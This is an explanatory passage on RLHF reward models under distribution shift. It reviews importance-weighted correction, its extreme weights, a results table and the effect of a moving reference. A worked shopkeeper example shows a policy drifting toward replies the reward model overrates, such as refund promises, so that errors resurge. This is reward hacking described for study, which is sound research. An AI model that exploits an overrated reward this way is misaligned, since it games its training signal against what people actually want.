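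Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data may not solve this. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches the person's true reward, training finds the setting that fits best on the replies in the data, and a different distribution of replies generally has a different best setting. If some setting did match the true reward, it would be best for both distributions, and only a lack of data on rare replies would cause errors.

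They demonstrate the loss of accuracy in a small artificial task with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden neurons. The reward model ranked the first policy's actions well but became inaccurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then began to fall.

Their remedy is importance weighting, which retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy π would be likely to produce. If π₀ wrote the two replies in a pair, the weight is

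(π(preferred) · π(rejected)) / (π₀(preferred) · π₀(rejected)).

If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred reply and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. The method needs no new labels, and three rounds of it brought the policy close to the optimum in the artificial task.

With long texts, the weights become extreme. If two replies have 100 tokens each and the current policy makes every token 5% more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,000. A few pairs could then dominate training. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so it is of little use here without adjustment.

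The language model experiments used about 278,000 comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the person, and it always preferred the reply it scored higher, so these labels had no noise. It also judged how often the final replies beat reference replies:

| Task and model | Standard training | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (average of three runs) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
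| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

When GPT 4.1 Nano supplied and judged the comparisons instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4% with three stages.

The weights may not have caused these gains. Ackermann and colleagues limit the weights by raising each one to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of 10⁴³ into about 1.1. Most pairs therefore count almost equally when the reward model is retrained.

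Standard training penalises the language model for moving away from the starting model, whereas the new method penalises it for moving away from the previous stage's model. In a test with one run per variant, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the model from which distance is measured raised the win rate to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement thus came from this change, although weakening the penalty in standard training was not enough to match the full method.

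### How mistakes can start again

Suppose the shopkeeper's program scores replies that promise a refund 3 points above other replies, when they are actually worse. The starting model promises a refund once in 1,000 replies, so only about one pair in 500 contains exactly one such reply. The program ranks all the other pairs correctly, so its error rate seems to have leveled off near zero.

The program then tilts its policy towards high scores. With η = 1, the share of replies that promise a refund rises to about 2%, and the program misorders about 4% of pairs. With η = 2, the share is 29% and the program misorders 41% of pairs, which is 200 times the error rate before the tilt, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

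If the shopkeeper is still answering questions, her corrections will soon lower the score for refunds. The policy may then move to another kind of reply that the reward model overrates, and the model will start making mistakes again. If she stopped answering during the plateau, nobody corrects the score for refunds.

Bounds that hold against an adversary allow for this drift because they cover any sequence of replies. Drift can delay the mistakes but can't raise their total above the bound, as long as the other assumptions hold. Guarantees such as Luo and colleagues' assume a fixed distribution, so they don't apply once the policy has changed.

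The greedy-refitting theorem allows some drift because every policy is a tilt of the same π₀, which gives each reply a minimum probability. A moving reference weakens this protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η = 3, one tilt leaves a reply with at least about 5% of its original probability. After three tilts, each starting from the previous policy, the minimum is about 0.01% of the original. Ackermann and colleagues use a moving reference, and Asghari and colleagues keep the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters.

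None of these studies counts how many corrections a deep reward model needs before it stops changing or making mistakes. Asghari and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues mainly report win rates, which can rise while the reward model still misorders many pairs. To get this count, researchers would have to fix a tolerance, compare the reward model's choices with a known true reward, and keep checking as the policy learns, even after the curve looks flat.
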